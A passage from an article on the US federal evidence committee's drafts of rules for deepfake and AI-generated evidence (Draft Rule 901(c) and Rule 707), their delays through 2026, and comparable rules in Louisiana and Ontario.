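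One member asked whether judges could follow the draft's procedure without an amendment to the rules. They can already follow the first half, which requires a challenger to offer evidence of fakery. The Iowa court in *Amyda* rejected a claim of fakery because the defendant had no evidence for it, although the New York majority in *M.S.* excluded videos without such evidence. Federal judges cannot follow the second half, which requires the proponent to prove authenticity by a preponderance of the evidence, because Rule 901(a) requires them to admit an item that meets the sufficiency standard. They might still exclude the item as unfairly prejudicial under Rule 403.

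The strongest reason for a new rule is therefore Capra's point that a witness who recognises the faces can get a video to the jury despite good evidence that it is fake. Even a skilled judge cannot change the low standard that allows this. Capra's point does not show how often the standard leads to a wrong verdict, and none of the federal cases Capra collected clearly involved a convincing deepfake that reached a jury because the standard was too low.

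### Arguments that no video can be trusted

Capra also hoped the draft would discourage the liar's dividend, but its text covers only whether the judge admits an item of evidence. It does not forbid a lawyer who has failed the first step from telling jurors that the video might be a deepfake.

The draft note relies on two powers that judges already have. They can exclude general evidence about fakery under Rule 403, as in *Peterson*, and they can restrict lawyers' arguments, for which the note cites *Lee v. City of Troy*. Neither power depends on Draft Rule 901(c), so the note would mainly serve as a reminder to use them.

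A judge would have to be careful with that reminder in a criminal trial. A defendant may say he was elsewhere and the video is wrong. That argument may be weak without supporting evidence, but it is a claim about his own case, which is different from telling jurors they can no longer believe anything they see.

### Three years of drafting

By November 2024, the committee had replaced the Grossman and Grimm version with a two-step draft close to the present one. The note that the Advisory Committee on Evidence Rules (2024) considered at that month's meeting covered audio and video altered by "artificial intelligence". Later versions cover any kind of item but apply only to generative AI. At the same meeting, members were more willing to regulate output acknowledged to come from AI. Law360's *Judiciary Advisers Back Development Of AI Evidence Rules* quotes Judge Sullivan as being "more confident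 that we do need a rule for this one."

That became Rule 707, which Furman recommended for public comment in May 2025. It covers AI output that a party offers without an expert when the same conclusion from a human would count as expert testimony. That party would have to show that the output rests on sufficient data and reliable methods, properly applied to the case. Of the 59 written comments, 27 opposed the rule, 27 supported it with changes and three supported it without reservation. A revised version replaces "machine-generated" with "artificial intelligence" and would ordinarily require an expert to explain the system to the court. Rule 707 is not about deepfakes, but it would apply to a detection program's result if a party showed a jury a printout reading "86 percent likely fake" without an expert to explain it.

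In spring 2025, however, the committee decided to keep the deepfake draft ready instead of publishing it, as UIC Law Library's *A Deepfake Evidentiary Rule (Just in Case)* recounts. That November, some members wanted to publish it the following spring. Others wanted to survey judges first, but a government shutdown had closed the research centre they needed for the survey. The committee was not convinced that litigants often offered deepfakes in federal court, or that judges needed new rules to handle them.

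In April 2026, Capra argued for publishing the draft for comment because rulemaking is slow. The committee would not return to the draft for a year after publication. It could then withdraw the draft if few cases had appeared, and it would have saved a year if many had. He said the committee had published Rule 707 in the same spirit. Bloomberg Government's *Judiciary Panel Debates AI, Deepfakes as Shutdown Continues* (2025) quotes Furman as saying publication "does not mean that we are committed to adopting this rule."

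In May, a member replied that the committee had traditionally published drafts when it was ready to change the rules, so the public might misunderstand one published to gather information. The committee put off both rules until after the October panels. The Justice Department's opposition contrasted with the Trump administration's AI Action Plan of July 2025, which had favoured exploring a deepfake standard similar to the draft.

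Furman wrote afterwards that the draft would be "ready to go without delay" if the committee decided it was needed. Having a draft ready would save only the time needed to write it. The public comment period and later approvals would still take about two and a half years. By Furman's own timetable, a rule approved for comment in spring 2026 could not take effect before December 2028. On the same schedule, a rule approved for comment in spring 2027 could not take effect before December 2029.

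Supporters of waiting see the delay as a reason to get the rule right, because a poor rule would also take years to correct. The committee still had not decided whether the rule should cover all AI or only generative AI. LCJ described the October event as a chance to examine whether either rule was necessary.

The Boston panels did not produce agreement. Overley (2026) reported on 3 November that officials were moving towards shelving the project, which had been slowed by concerns about the burden on litigators, the difficulty of defining AI, and technology changing faster than policy. He did not report a final decision, and a committee can return to a shelved draft.

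### Louisiana and Ontario

Louisiana's Act 250 of 2025 requires lawyers to use reasonable diligence to verify that evidence is authentic before they offer it to a court. This duty applies earlier than Draft Rule 901(c) and does not depend on an opponent challenging the evidence. A lawyer whose client brings in a threatening voicemail would have good reason to ask for the phone and the original message. But the wife in Schlegel's example might apply for her order without a lawyer, and the plaintiffs who submitted the *Mendones* deepfakes in California apparently did not have one. Even a diligent lawyer may not catch a client who has prepared a convincing story.

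Ontario may soon have rules on AI-generated evidence in civil cases. Its Civil Rules Committee has sent proposals to the province's attorney general, according to Legal 500's *New Civil Procedure Rules For AI-Generated Evidence Arriving Soon* (2026), written by a member of the subcommittee that worked on them. In the version lawyers saw in 2025, a party could challenge evidence as AI-generated or altered. The court would exclude the evidence unless the party offering it showed, on the balance of probabilities, that its value as proof exceeded its prejudicial effect.

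This resembles the second half of Grossman and Grimm's test. The proponent would not have to prove directly that the recording was genuine, but a judge could hardly assess its value without considering whether it was. The Toronto Lawyers' Association objected, much as the US Justice Department did, that courts could already apply existing law to AI evidence. Lawyers who regularly deal with deepfakes were more worried.

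Ontario's proposals would also require parties who offer AI-generated evidence to disclose the system, how its developer trained it and the prompts they used. That would help a court assess an accident reconstruction acknowledged to be AI-generated. A person passing off a deepfake as a real recording would not disclose the prompt, so the court would still depend on the other side to challenge it and on evidence from the phone, witnesses and records.
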